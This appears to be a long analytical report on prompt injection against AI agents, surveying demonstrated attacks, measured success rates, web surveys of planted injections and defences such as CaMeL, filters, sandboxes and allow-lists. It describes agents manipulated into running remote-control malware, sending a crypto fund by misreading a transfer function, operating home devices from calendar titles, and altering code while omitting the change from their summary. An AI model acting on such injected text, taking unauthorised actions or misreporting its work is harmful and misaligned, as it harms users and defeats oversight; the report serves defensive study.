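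The program was ordinary remote-control malware. It connected to Rehberger's server and gave him a command line on Devin's machine. He could then explore the machine and run commands without further prompt injection.

In some early attempts, Devin cancelled the program soon after starting it. Rehberger then set his server to send commands as soon as a connection opened. An attacker could then steal secrets within milliseconds and install a backdoor before Devin reacted, so an agent may notice its mistake too late to prevent harm.

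Devin ran on its own machine, so the damage would depend on which passwords and company networks its owner had given it access to. Rehberger reported the problem to Cognition on 6 April 2025. The company acknowledged the report, but when he published more than 120 days later, it had not answered his questions about a fix.

An attacker can also hide the malware from the agent. Mozilla's security researchers built a repository that contained no malicious code, only normal-looking setup instructions. When an expected error occurred, Claude Code ran the suggested repair command, which fetched the attacker's commands from the internet and executed them. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026) reports that this gave the attacker remote control with the developer's privileges. Inspecting the repository more closely would not have helped much,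 because the attacker's commands arrived only when the repair command ran.

Prompt injection can also come after code execution. In a test by NVIDIA, a malicious package that was already running code wrote an AGENTS.md file for Codex. The file made Codex add a five-minute delay to a program and leave the change out of its summary. *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* reports OpenAI's response that this added no significant risk beyond that of the compromised package. That is reasonable with regard to access, which the attacker already had, but the injection also let the attacker use the agent to alter the developer's code and hide the change from anyone relying on its summary.

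### Money and household devices

An injection can cause a loss without running any code if the application has a tool that moves money. In November 2024, players in a public contest paid to send messages to Freysa, an agent that controlled a cryptocurrency fund and was instructed not to release it. The winner took the whole fund, about $47,000. According to The Decoder, the player claimed administrator access, told the model that its function for sending money was for receiving it, and then announced a deposit. The model called the function, which sent the player the money.

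The attack on the Freysa agent was a direct injection, which the organisers had invited. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) reports that 195 players made 482 attempts. The single success doesn't show how often ordinary payment agents would fail, because players could keep changing their wording and a bank would be unlikely to let a model's interpretation of a function decide whether its entire balance could be transferred out.

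Physical effects also depend on what the application controls. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, put instructions in the titles of calendar invitations and sent them to their own accounts. Google's Gemini assistant read the titles when the user asked about upcoming meetings. Google had prevented the part of the assistant that read the calendar from calling the part that ran the home, but the calendar text still reached the central model that directed both. Following the instructions, that model waited until the user said something like "thanks", then opened the windows, switched on the boiler or turned on the lights in a researcher's flat.

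The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical risks, but their likelihood score measures how easy an attack is, not how often anyone tries it. It averages six factors, each scored from 0 to 3. For most of the attacks, these were equipment (3), expertise (2), opportunity (3), knowledge of the target (2), preparation time (3) and user involvement (2):

(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5.

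A score of 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely", so an attack that no criminal has ever used can get the top rating. A burglar would also need to know whose windows the assistant could open and when the flat was empty.

The researchers reported the attacks in February 2025. Google called the attacks "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them working on the real product. By the time the study came out, Google had added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and filters for injected instructions.

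## How often do these attacks succeed, and how often do they happen?

Nassi and colleagues showed that a calendar invitation could open the windows in a researcher's home. Their demonstration did not establish how often such an invitation would work or whether criminals have ever sent one. Researchers measure an attack's success rate by running it many times on a known model in a laboratory. To find out whether criminals use it, they need records of real incidents, which are much scarcer than laboratory results.

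### Success rates in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, has some of the most detailed recent figures. It includes results from a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan created with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and AI developers. Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to hijack agents, and it selected 1,804 contest attacks that transferred well between models. These attacks cover 37 scenarios in which an agent might leak private data, destroy files or make an unwanted payment.

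Anthropic also reports tests with Shade, a Gray Swan tool that learns to write better injections. In a separate browser test, Anthropic used attacks developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The table gives results for three models with reasoning on and without Anthropic's safeguards specific to prompt injection.

| Test | Attacker | Attempts per scenario | Measure | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | Fable 5 |
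|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | Fixed attacks from contests | 15 | Chance of at least one success | 1.0% | 4.8% | 6.5% |
| Coding, older Shade | Trained on the test scenarios against earlier models | 200 | Successful attempts | 9.26% | 2.68% | 9.70% |
| Coding, newer Shade | Trained longer on the same scenarios | 200 | Successful attempts | 56.87% | 90.93% | 86.87% |
| Computer use, Shade | Trained on the test scenarios | 200 | Successful attempts | 0.07% | 0.18% | 2.50% |
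| Browser | Fixed attacks developed against Opus 4.7 | 10 | Successful attempts | 2.64% | 2.09% | 6.04% |

For Fable 5.1, the results range from 0.07% to nearly 57%. Anthropic calls the newer Shade test highly permissive because the attacker practised on the test scenarios themselves and got 200 attempts at each. A criminal usually doesn't know exactly how a target has set up its agent, and repeated failures may attract attention. But some popular products have the same set-up for everyone, so an attacker can practise on an ordinary account.

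Damianakis and Psounis found that only about 2% of the distinct submissions to two public contests, LLMail-Inject and the SaTML CTF, achieved their goal. That figure includes every discarded draft, but an attacker who finds wording that works can keep using it.

### Why results from different tests cannot be ranked together

The attacker used in a test can change which model looks safer. Opus 5 resisted the older coding attacker better than Fable 5.1 did, but it did much worse than Fable 5.1 against the newer one.

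Results from the same benchmark can also stop being comparable when the benchmark changes. In July, Anthropic reported that attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*). In September, the figure for Opus 5 was 4.8%, but Anthropic had since added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its results and changed how it ran the models, so the rise doesn't show that Opus 5 got worse. For the same reason, Fable 5.1's September figure of 1.0% can't be compared with the July figure of 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

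Comparisons within one edition are better but still imperfect. In September, the best model from another company was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, with an attack success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts. Most others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their dedicated injection safeguards, while Anthropic believes it tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include extra protection. Anthropic also left out models that contestants had attacked directly, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than its competitors. The results therefore cover only attacks developed against other models, and someone working on one model directly could do better.

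The model named in a result did not always answer the request. When Anthropic's filters detect a possible cybersecurity or biology risk, they can pass a Fable 5.1 request to an older model, usually Opus 4.8. In the newer coding test, this happened to about 64% of requests, and every successful attack came through the older model. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself without a successful attack, but this is weak evidence that it is immune, because the filters may have passed on the more dangerous requests. The combined success rate matters more to a customer, because the attacker benefits whichever model follows the injected instructions.

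The success rate also depends heavily on the task. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test in February 2026. When it operated a graphical interface with reasoning on and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By September, Fable 5.1 did far worse in coding than in computer use under Shade. A model's score in one setting is therefore a poor guide to its safety in another, and which setting is safer depends on the attacks.

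Headlines often leave out these conditions. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a July result of a 0% attack success rate across 129 browser scenarios. In the September browser test, attacks on the same model succeeded in 7 of 110 scenarios without safeguards and in none with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on.

### How repeated attempts add up

Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of another. The chance that an attempt fails is 0.98, so the chance that 100 in a row fail is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.13. The chance of at least one success is

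1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

An attack that succeeds 2% of the time has an 87% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts. At a 1% success rate, the chance is still 63%. Willison argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is "effectively worthless" because attackers look for the few that still get through. His claim is too strong for a target that an attacker can reach only once or twice, but it fits an inbox that accepts mail from anyone.

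Real attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance, the success rate would be about 38% after ten and 99% after 100. The measured rate rises more slowly because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, and extra attempts achieve little in scenarios where the model resists almost every attack.

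Suppose that each attempt has a 20% chance of success in one scenario out of ten and no chance in the other nine. The average is again 2% per attempt. After 100 attempts, the attacker will almost certainly have succeeded in the weak scenario and nowhere else, so the success rate across scenarios is 10% rather than 87%.

Successful attacks in Anthropic's tests were unevenly spread across scenarios. In the computer-use test, all five successful attempts against Opus 5 came from one of the 14 scenarios. In the older coding test, 2.68% of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded. With 200 attempts per scenario, the attacker succeeded in 27 of the 40 scenarios. If every attempt had independently had a 2.68% chance, the attacker would almost certainly have succeeded in nearly all of them.

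Attempts also aren't independent when an attacker sends one fixed message to many identical systems. Suppose 100 companies use the same office assistant, and 2% of possible messages always work on it while the rest never do. An attacker who picks one message at random and sends it to all 100 has a 2% chance of compromising every company and a 98% chance of compromising none. If the attacker picks a separate random message for each company, the chance of compromising at least one is about 87%. In practice, a model's output varies from run to run, and the companies' mailboxes and settings differ, so the results would be less extreme.

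The attacker can also buy the same assistant, test messages on it privately and send only one that works. The average success rate of untested messages is then a poor measure of the risk to the 100 companies. Anthropic warns that an email sent to a thousand inboxes compromises every agent that summarises it. This is true only if the message works reliably on all of them, but private testing helps attackers find such a message.

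An attacker who can learn from failures, as the players in the Freysa contest could, can succeed more often than a calculation that assumes independent attempts suggests, because later attempts are more likely to work than earlier ones. To interpret a success rate, readers therefore need to know how many attempts the attacker had and whether the attacker could see the results and try again.

### What a demonstration proves

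Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. The methods included attacking Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, and poisoning an agent's memory. Such demonstrations are strong evidence that a weakness exists outside a simplified laboratory set-up, but poor evidence of how often an attack works. Researchers keep changing an attack until it succeeds, and they seldom publish the products they failed to break.

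Radware's 100% success rate for ShadowLeak, for example, applies only to the version of the attack that finally worked. The result was enough reason for OpenAI to fix Deep Research, but it doesn't show that any email with hidden instructions would have worked every time, or that criminals were sending such emails.

### Injections found on the web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang et al., 2026) reports a search for injections that people had placed on websites. The researchers searched for 3,963 known phrases across about 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public web archive. They added material from two services that scan the internet for connected machines, then checked the matches partly by hand. They confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

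The Common Crawl part contained 9,676 of those pages, or about eight per million addresses. This rate doesn't measure an agent's chance of encountering an injection, because agents don't visit pages at random and the archive contains no private email.

The researchers sorted the injections by apparent purpose. Some had several, so the figures add up to more than the total.

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
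|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop it from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Detect automated visitors | 3,096 |
| Replace the task, with no clear further aim | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source, website or job candidate | 1,521 |
| Obtain secrets or a system prompt | 13 |

Of the 13 attempts to extract information, nine targeted a system prompt and four targeted other secrets. Another 157 injections, in the disruption category, contained destructive commands, such as ones to delete files or a database, which could do serious harm if an agent with the right tools carried them out. Most of the other injections look like part of a dispute between websites and the companies that collect their content. Site operators had placed 78% of all the injections, and the most common text was a request for the AI to produce random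 numbers.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models obeyed the injections. They took 100 distinct injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, presented in four formats. By their count, the models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). Small models given only the page's plain text did so in 8% of runs. Formats that preserved the page's structure had lower rates, partly because the structure shows that text is hidden. Some of the longer inputs also exceeded small models' limits and produced errors, which counted as neither success nor resistance. The study tested summaries rather than full agents with tools, and obeying could mean something as harmless as answering in German.

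A Google survey published in April 2026 reached a similar conclusion about motives. Its researchers searched Common Crawl for familiar injection phrases, had Gemini classify the matches and reviewed the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to manipulate search results, notes telling AI systems how to summarise a page, and traps for unwanted crawlers, one of which led to a page that never finished loading. A small number of injections tried to steal data or delete files, but these looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. The researchers saw no significant use of the more advanced data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025.

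The number of malicious injections nonetheless rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Both surveys searched Common Crawl for known phrases, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent methods would be.

The security company Forcepoint described ten injections on live web pages the same month. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, some only told an AI to credit a page's content to a particular consultant or not to discuss a page. Others tried to delete files, obtain an API key or send $5,000 through PayPal. Forcepoint calls the payment instruction "weaponized" because it names an exact amount and gives every step. Those details are reasonable evidence of what its author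 wanted, but the article doesn't report that any agent obeyed or that anyone lost money. The injection aimed at the API key may have come from an exercise, because it also told the AI not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden prize in a hacking contest.

Later reports suggest more interest from criminals. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. The hidden text is evidence of attempts and the tools are evidence of intent, but neither establishes that a theft occurred.

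### How good is the evidence of real attacks?

To prove that an injection caused a loss, an investigator has to show that an agent read the attacker's text, obeyed it, and caused the damage by doing so. None of the best-known cases combines this proof with an unwilling victim and a documented loss of money or data. Nobody has proved that an injection provided the key used against Cline, Freysa's organisers had invited people to attack it, and Check Point did not name the company in its account of disabled logging. Forever Security stopped the attack it found before it did meaningful damage, according to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*.

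Real attacks could still be more common than the record shows. Thefts like those in *Silent Egress* and ShadowLeak usually give the user no sign of a leak, so many victims would have no reason to complain. To confirm a suspected attack, a company needs logs of everything the model read and every tool it called. If the instructions came from a web page, the attacker may have changed the page since.

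Providers can also fix a hosted service without customers installing anything, and the public may never hear of the flaw. The public might never have heard of the link-following weakness in Claude, which Anthropic said it had already found, if Paul had not published his attack. Some attacks never enter a catalogue of software flaws. Forever Security says there is nothing to patch in the agents it tested, because they are designed to follow instruction files.

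The web surveys miss most social media, pages behind a login, and sites that show the injection only to AI visitors. Searching for familiar phrases also misses injections disguised as routine requests, as in EchoLeak. The surveys' low counts of data theft are therefore minimums, and they provide little evidence about attacks by email.

Other counts are probably too high. Of the 31,206 phrases that Khodayari and colleagues first matched, only about half were injections. Google found that most simple matches came from harmless material, such as articles about prompt injection. A security product that reports every match as an attack could report twice the true number.

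Definitions can inflate a count too. Khodayari and colleagues classify requests for nonsense output as offensive, even though many were probably site owners' protests against scraping. *Indirect Prompt Injection*, a paper from Akamai, which sells security services, says that people often call direct injection "jailbreaking". A count based on that usage would include every user who tries to get a chatbot to write a phishing email, even though no application or third party is under attack.

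Forcepoint, Zscaler and Forever Security also sell protection, so they benefit when the threat appears large. Their findings may still be accurate, and security companies are often the only outsiders who can see customers' computers. But they choose which cases to publish and rarely say how many systems they examined, so readers can't use their reports to work out how often attacks happen.

The kind of agent that reads a site may affect what attackers put there. In Nakibly's search of GitHub, where coding agents often have access to passwords and keys, about 0.8% of the hidden texts tried to steal credentials from other people's agents, roughly ten times the share of data-theft attempts in the web survey. The two studies used different definitions and the numbers are small, but the harmlessness of most injections on ordinary web pages is weak evidence of safety for a company whose agents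 hold valuable credentials.

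## Which defences break the chain, and how well do they hold?

Few attacks have been confirmed, so developers have to judge a defence by how it works and how it performs in tests. Some defences make the model less likely to follow an injected instruction. Others use ordinary code to rule out an action, whatever the model outputs. A filter that removes most malicious emails only makes a successful attack less likely, but an office assistant with no tool for sending mail can't send any. Such a rule covers only the actions its programmer thought of, and the code may contain mistakes, but an attacker can't get past it just by rewording an email.

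| Stage of the attack | Defence | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| The text arrives | Input filter | Lowers a probability |
| The model decides whether to obey | Training to rank instructions, marking untrusted text | Lowers a probability |
| The model turns text into tool calls | Fixed plan, separate models, tracking of sources | Enforces a rule |
| Persistence | Review of memory writes | Enforces a pause, but the reviewer may misjudge |
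| Command and control | Block on live web pages | Enforces a rule |
| Lateral movement | Limits on which agents can call each other | Enforces a rule |
| Action on objective | Least privilege, sandbox, outbound allow-list | Enforces a rule |
| Action on objective | Human approval | Enforces a pause, but the person may misjudge |

### Training, marking and filtering

Providers train models to rank instructions by source. The vendor documents that Damianakis and Psounis summarise give no authority to retrieved documents, uploaded files, automatically saved memories or tool outputs. A model that always followed this ranking would never act on an instruction just because it appeared in an email, but training only makes models more likely to follow it.

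Developers can also mark untrusted text. Microsoft's Spotlighting signals which passages came from outside, while prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after them. Lan and colleagues tried simple defences of this kind on their small model, with 30 runs each. With labelled tags around the web page, the agent still contacted the attacker's server in every run. A warning in the system prompt reduced this to 67% of runs, and using both reduced it to 57%, only three runs fewer than the warning alone.

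An input filter is usually a separate, smaller model that checks text before the assistant reads it. Filters also block some harmless text. Suppose 10 of 10,000 emails are malicious, and a filter flags nine of them along with 2% of the harmless ones. That 2% is about 200 emails, so fewer than one in 20 flagged emails is an attack. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that two filters, PIGuard and ProtectAI, cut the number of tasks agents completed by a quarter to a half, because they also removed text the agents needed.

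### What happened when attackers adapted

Developers often test these defences on a fixed set of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested 12 published defences, two of them aimed mainly at jailbreaks, against attackers who could revise their attempts. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

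The attacks' success rate against Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching rose from as low as 1% with fixed attacks to more than 95%. Against Meta SecAlign, an open model trained to resist injection, it rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four filters failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, failed 71% of the time. Over 500 people also competed to break the defences. Together they succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them.

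These attackers had plenty of computing power, and those attacking filters could see how confident the filter was, which a stranger writing to an office assistant usually can't. The rates are therefore not forecasts of real attacks, but they show that a near-zero score on fixed attacks is weak evidence of how well a defence would hold up against a determined attacker. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

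Ma and colleagues later gave the attacker much less help, telling it only whether an injection had worked and allowing it six rounds to improve the wording. On GPT-4o mini, the attack success rate still rose from 0% to 28% against PIGuard, and from 12.6% to 33.4% against another filter, DataFilter. CaMeL and ROPE, which track where data came from, resisted the attacks much better.

The same study found that a defence can score well because the model behind it already resists the attack. With no defence, the fixed attack worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time, so almost any filter in front of that model would look excellent.

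Filters did worst when the user's request left the choice of action to outside text, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. The attacker can then write the injection as one more item on the list, which gives a filter that looks for suspicious commands little to detect. On GPT-4o mini, adapted attacks got past PIGuard 54% of the time in these tasks, compared with 17% when the user had specified the action and its details.

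### Fixing the plan and separating the models

In plan-then-execute designs, the agent decides on its actions before it reads anything untrusted. If the employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the plan is to fetch the messages, summarise them and show her the result. An email telling the agent to send out a contract can't make it do so, because the plan is already fixed and has no step for sending anything.

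Restricting an agent to defend against prompt injection also limits what it can do for its user. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper whose designs deliberately stop agents from solving arbitrary tasks. For example, an assistant that must fix its plan before reading an email can't follow an instruction to "deal with" it if the email's contents determine what needs doing.

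An assistant that handles email still has to read untrusted text. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the work between two models. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools, while a privileged model plans the work and can use tools but never sees that text. The quarantined model stores its results under labels, which the privileged model uses to refer to the results without seeing them.

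Researchers at Google DeepMind found a gap in this design. If the plan is to send a document to an address mentioned in some meeting notes, an injection in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, so the document goes to the attacker even though the plan is unchanged. Their 2025 defence, CaMeL, addresses this by also tracking where each piece of data came from.

### CaMeL and one request to the office assistant

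Suppose the employee asks the assistant to send Dana, a supplier, the contract she requested in her last email. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, and Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the mechanism, which would handle this request roughly as follows:

1. The privileged model sees only the employee's request. It writes a short program that gets Dana's last email, extracts her address and the contract's name, fetches the contract and sends it.
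2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It fetches the email and tags the text as coming from an outsider.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address and a document name. An injection can change these two values but can't add a step to the program.
4. The interpreter tags both values as untrusted because they came from the email. It then fetches the contract, which has a tag listing who may read it.
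5. Before the interpreter sends anything, a policy written in code checks the tags and allows or refuses the action.

Let S(a) be the set of sources behind address a, T the set of trusted sources, and R(d) the set of addresses whose owners may read document d. A strict policy would allow the message only if

S(a) ⊆ T and a ∈ R(d).

If hidden text in the email replaces Dana's address with the attacker's, the message fails both conditions. But a message to Dana's real address also fails the first condition, because that address came from the email. The developer could let the policy accept addresses already in the employee's contacts, or have the assistant ask the employee to approve the message.

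The injection could instead change the document's name so that the assistant fetches a salary list. The policy blocks this if Dana isn't allowed to read the list. But if she is allowed to read several contracts, the assistant could still send her the wrong one.

### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reproduces CaMeL's own results on the AgentDojo benchmark. With OpenAI's o4-mini, one of 963 attacks succeeded, and with Gemini 2.5 Pro none did. The share of tasks completed varied much more:

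| Group of tasks | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 62.5% | 52.8% |
| Workspace | 81.4% | 53.8% |
| Slack | 68.6% | 48.6% |
| Travel | 74.3% | 1.4% |

Other researchers also found that CaMeL reduces the number of tasks completed. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, tested an adapted version of CaMeL's published code. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but without attacks CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The competitor's adaptation may have performed worse than CaMeL can, but Ma and colleagues also found that, on four of five models, CaMeL reduced task completion more than any other defence they tested. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed.

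One drawback is that the privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's output before it has seen any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that developers must therefore describe the output's format in advance, which it treats as a modest, one-off job.

Planning every step before seeing the screen is much harder for an agent that clicks through websites and desktop programs, because the plan must allow for every pop-up and failed click. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that such plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches on AgentDojo. Their version of CaMeL kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

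Enforcement can disrupt the user's task less. *Kairos* (2026) describes a system that refuses an injected action and tells the agent to continue with the rest of the user's request. It reduced attack success from 47.0% to 2.7% without lowering the share of tasks completed when there was no attack. On more open-ended tasks under attack, though, the agent completed 37% with Kairos and 56% without it.

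### What CaMeL leaves open

If the employee only wants a summary of an email, the quarantined model can return a false one. No policy stops this, because showing her a summary is a permitted action. CaMeL can record that the summary came from an outsider's email, but it can't check whether a claim in the summary is true, such as that an invoice was approved.

False content can also steer a plan that has several branches, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, and the agent clicked it because its plan included a step for dismissing such notices. The attacker chose where an existing action led without adding any to the plan. Fixing the plan in advance protects the order and choice of actions, but it does not ensure that the information they depend on is true.

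The tracking can be incomplete. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL tags a variable when a secret causes the code to change it, but not when the secret causes the code to leave it unchanged. Suppose a program sets a flag to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if an account balance is low. If the flag is still "yes", it reveals a high balance but may carry no tag. An outsider doesn't write CaMeL's program, so this leak would require a program that happened to contain such a pattern. Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL can leak one bit each time a policy blocks an attempt and the program tries again.

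CaMeL also checks its policies only when the program calls a tool. It has no natural way to express a requirement about the whole task, such as that a security agent must close every incident ticket it opens. CaMeLoT adds this by checking the program before it runs against rules such as

Always(open(ticket) ⇒ Eventually(closed(ticket))).

If the program fails, CaMeLoT gives the privileged model a sequence of steps that would break the rule and prompts it to repair the plan. This avoids running a plan that would fail at its last step. However, CaMeLoT can reject safe plans because it simplifies how loops behave.

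### Permissions, sandboxes and outgoing traffic

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its work requires. An assistant that runs under the employee's own account is already limited to what she can open, but most requests need far less. One of AgentDojo's built-in defences chooses the tools for each task before the agent reads untrusted data. In banking tests with a DeepSeek model, *The Same Zero* (2026) found that this defence stopped all 576 attacks but cut the share of tasks the agent completed from 87% to 25%. Only 4.3% of the attacks had worked without any defence, so the customer would lose most of the agent's usefulness to prevent a small number of attacks.

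In tests by Ma and colleagues, Progent, which restricts tool calls according to the user's request, balanced security against task completion better. It reduced the task completion rate by at most 7 percentage points, and adapted attacks on GPT-4o mini succeeded 7.7% of the time, compared with 52.4% without a defence.

A sandbox limits which files and programs an agent can reach. It would have contained much of the damage from the malware that Devin downloaded, if it held no valuable passwords. The agent must not be able to change the sandbox's settings, in the way that GitHub Copilot could change the file that controlled its approvals. Lan and colleagues point out that a sandbox does little to stop data leaving in web requests if the agent is meant to browse the web.

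An outbound allow-list restricts where an application can send requests. In the tests by Lan and colleagues, it blocked every attempt to reach the attacker's server, even though the model tried in all 30 runs. This was an easy case because the attacker's site was not on the list. An attacker can get around the list by using a permitted service, as in the uploads to Anthropic's own API, or a trusted site that redirects visitors elsewhere. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) likewise points out that if a system allows outgoing mail, an injection can hide private data in a plausible message.

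A narrower rule can approve particular operations instead of whole sites. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes COBRA, a system that does this with approved maps of a website. An agent could then be allowed to read a supplier's order page but not post on its public forum. The paper leaves open how to check the meaning of free text inside an approved request, so a forum post the user wanted could still contain a secret.

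### Reviewing memory and asking for approval

An application can refuse to save memories from any response that draws on outside text. This would have prevented a web page from planting a lasting note in ChatGPT's memory, but it would also stop an assistant from remembering a supplier's new delivery day from an email. The application could instead ask the user to review each note, or save the note with a tag showing its source so a policy can limit its later use.

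Reviewing only the notes that the model asks to save is not enough. In the MemoryDojo tests, some memory systems automatically recorded the agent's work, which created new copies of the injected instruction. A reviewer may also approve a poisoned note that looks harmless, such as a preference for a particular brand.

Human approval has the same weakness. Code can make a payment wait for the employee's answer, but it can't ensure that she answers correctly. Lan and colleagues argue that users often can't judge a request to contact a website, especially when the injected text describes it as a routine connection check.

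Frequent approval requests may teach people to click "yes" without reading, which is called approval fatigue. The CaMeL paper acknowledges this danger, and Willison points out that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email when he was jet-lagged. These arguments are reasonable, but they are not measurements of how often people approve malicious requests from an agent. CaMeL can reduce interruptions because it needs to ask only when an action fails a policy. The employee is also more likely to notice a problem if the request shows the recipient's full address and the exact text to be sent.

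### What providers have adopted

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an optional mode in February for organisations at high risk, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June. In this mode, ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. It also turns off features including images in responses, Deep Research and Agent Mode, which closes the routes that ShadowLeak and the image attacks used. Workplace administrators can still allow particular apps and actions, so they have to consider who can read what those apps write.

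OpenAI says most users don't need Lockdown Mode. The company also labels some features "Elevated Risk", including network access for Codex, and says the industry hasn't yet fully addressed the risks of some network features. OpenAI says on its help page, quoted by Willison (2026), that an injection in a stored page or uploaded file can still affect the accuracy of an answer. Lockdown Mode therefore targets data theft and doesn't stop the injection itself.

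Google requires confirmation for sensitive actions, and Anthropic checks traffic leaving Cowork. These are enforced limits too, and both companies combine them with defences that depend on a model's judgement.

Damianakis and Psounis report that OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre have both said publicly since late 2025 that prompt injection can be contained but not eliminated. The CaMeL researchers also say that their own system does not solve the problem.

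### The case for better models and the case for enforced limits

Better-trained models can protect users without forbidding whole kinds of task. They are also the main technical defence against false summaries and misleading web pages, where the agent takes only permitted actions. The low attack success rate on Claude Haiku 4.5 shows that a model can resist a well-known attack without any added defence. Nasr and colleagues successfully attacked models trained on fixed or weak attacks, but note that image classifiers became meaningfully more robust when developers generated new attacks throughout training. The same approach might help language models.

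But a model's resistance may not carry over to new tasks or new attackers. Attack success against Meta SecAlign rose from 1.9% on AgentDojo to 9.0% on *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, even without attacks tailored to the model. Anthropic's results for Claude Fable 5.1 depended heavily on the attacker.

A limit enforced in code doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, and a reviewer can inspect the code. Garby and colleagues went further and proved that their agent correctly tracks how data flows through it. The agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL without policy checks, and two of 1,296 attacks succeeded against it. The proof doesn't cover whether the developer chose suitable policies.

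The argument for enforced limits is strongest where a single failure would be serious and hard to reverse, such as a large payment or the theft of a publishing key, especially if the attacker can keep trying. A rule that prevented misleading summaries would have to stop the assistant from summarising outsiders' mail at all, so most developers will have to rely on the model's resistance to injection and the employee's own checks.

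## How should an application be threat-modelled if injection is expected?

To threat-model an application, a team works out which parts of it are worth attacking, who could attack them, what route they would take and what would stop them. If the team expects some injections to succeed, it also has to work out what happens after the model obeys one.

### The case for assuming that some injections will succeed

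Brodt and colleagues recommend assuming that attackers will get instructions into the context window, and concentrating on the later stages of an attack. Nobody has a reliable way to make a model separate instructions from data, and an attacker can keep trying new wording, so some injection will probably work over the life of a product. The harm then depends on what the application lets the model do.

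David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre likewise says that if a system can't tolerate the risk that remains after careful design, it may be a poor use for a language model. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after databases had become a core part of many unprotected websites, and better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. He fears that companies now adding language models to most of their software will repeat the experience.

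OWASP is blunter in the 2026 edition of its list of risks: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" (quoted in Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, 2026). The assumption that a model can be fooled is only a basis for deciding permissions, and it doesn't excuse AI companies for selling weak models and leaving customers to contain the damage. A model that obeys one injection in 1,000 still causes far fewer incidents than one that obeys one in ten. It also gives fewer false summaries, which permissions can't prevent. David C himself lists marking untrusted text among the steps that reduce the risk.

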